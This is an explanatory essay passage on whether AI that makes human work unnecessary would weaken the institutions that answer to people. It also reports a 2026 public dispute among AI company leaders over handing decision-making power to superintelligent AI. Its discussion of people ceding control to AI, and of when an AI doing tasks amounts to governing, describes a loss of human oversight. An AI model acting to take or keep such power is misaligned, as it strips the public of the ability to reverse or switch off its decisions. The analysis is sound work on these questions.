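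Norway is a counterexample. It has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy with generous public services. It was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government no longer depends on its citizens economically. Retired people are a second counterexample. They do little paid work, yet many governments spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. A defender of the argument could answer that Norway still needs its workers, and that most voters who support pensions expect to draw one. Neither example shows what happens when hardly anybody's work is necessary, because no country has yet been in that position.

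Some critics think the argument underestimates what people could do with AI that reliably follows their wishes. Voters could ask it to explain a law or warn them that they were losing influence, and shareholders could tell it to protect their interests. This would help people who own something or whose votes still count, but it would do less about competition between organizations, since an AI that faithfully serves a company may advise it to replace its staff. The argument is also hard to test, because it describes a slow tendency and gives no date by which institutions should have become less responsive.

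Simon had answered an earlier pessimist, the economist Robert Heilbroner, in a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that "economic institutions, not technology" determine the level of employment, and pointed to an unemployment rate below 4% after half a century of rapid technical progress. Restrepo also relies on institutions when he suggests paying everyone an income from the gains or treating computing power as a public resource. Kulveit and his co-authors would ask why institutions that no longer needed people would adopt such policies. The best response is probably to adopt them early, while governments still depend on people's work.

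### Should people hand decisions to AI?

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give AI this power, and in many cases should. The article also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

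Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The report attributed the view to some employees, which is compatible with Amodei's denial that he holds it. Wang and Altman compete with Anthropic, so they had a commercial interest in the contrast. All three leaders publicly supported some form of human control, and it is unclear from their statements how much they would disagree about a particular decision.

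Amodei's distinction is clear for a driverless taxi. The passenger chooses the destination, and California can take the cars off the freeway. The distinction is less clear for a welfare office. An AI that decides each case is completing a task, but its thousands of decisions together determine who gets help. Whether such an AI is governing depends on who wrote the rules it applies, whether a family can get a decision reversed, and whether the office could still do the work if the public voted to switch the AI off.
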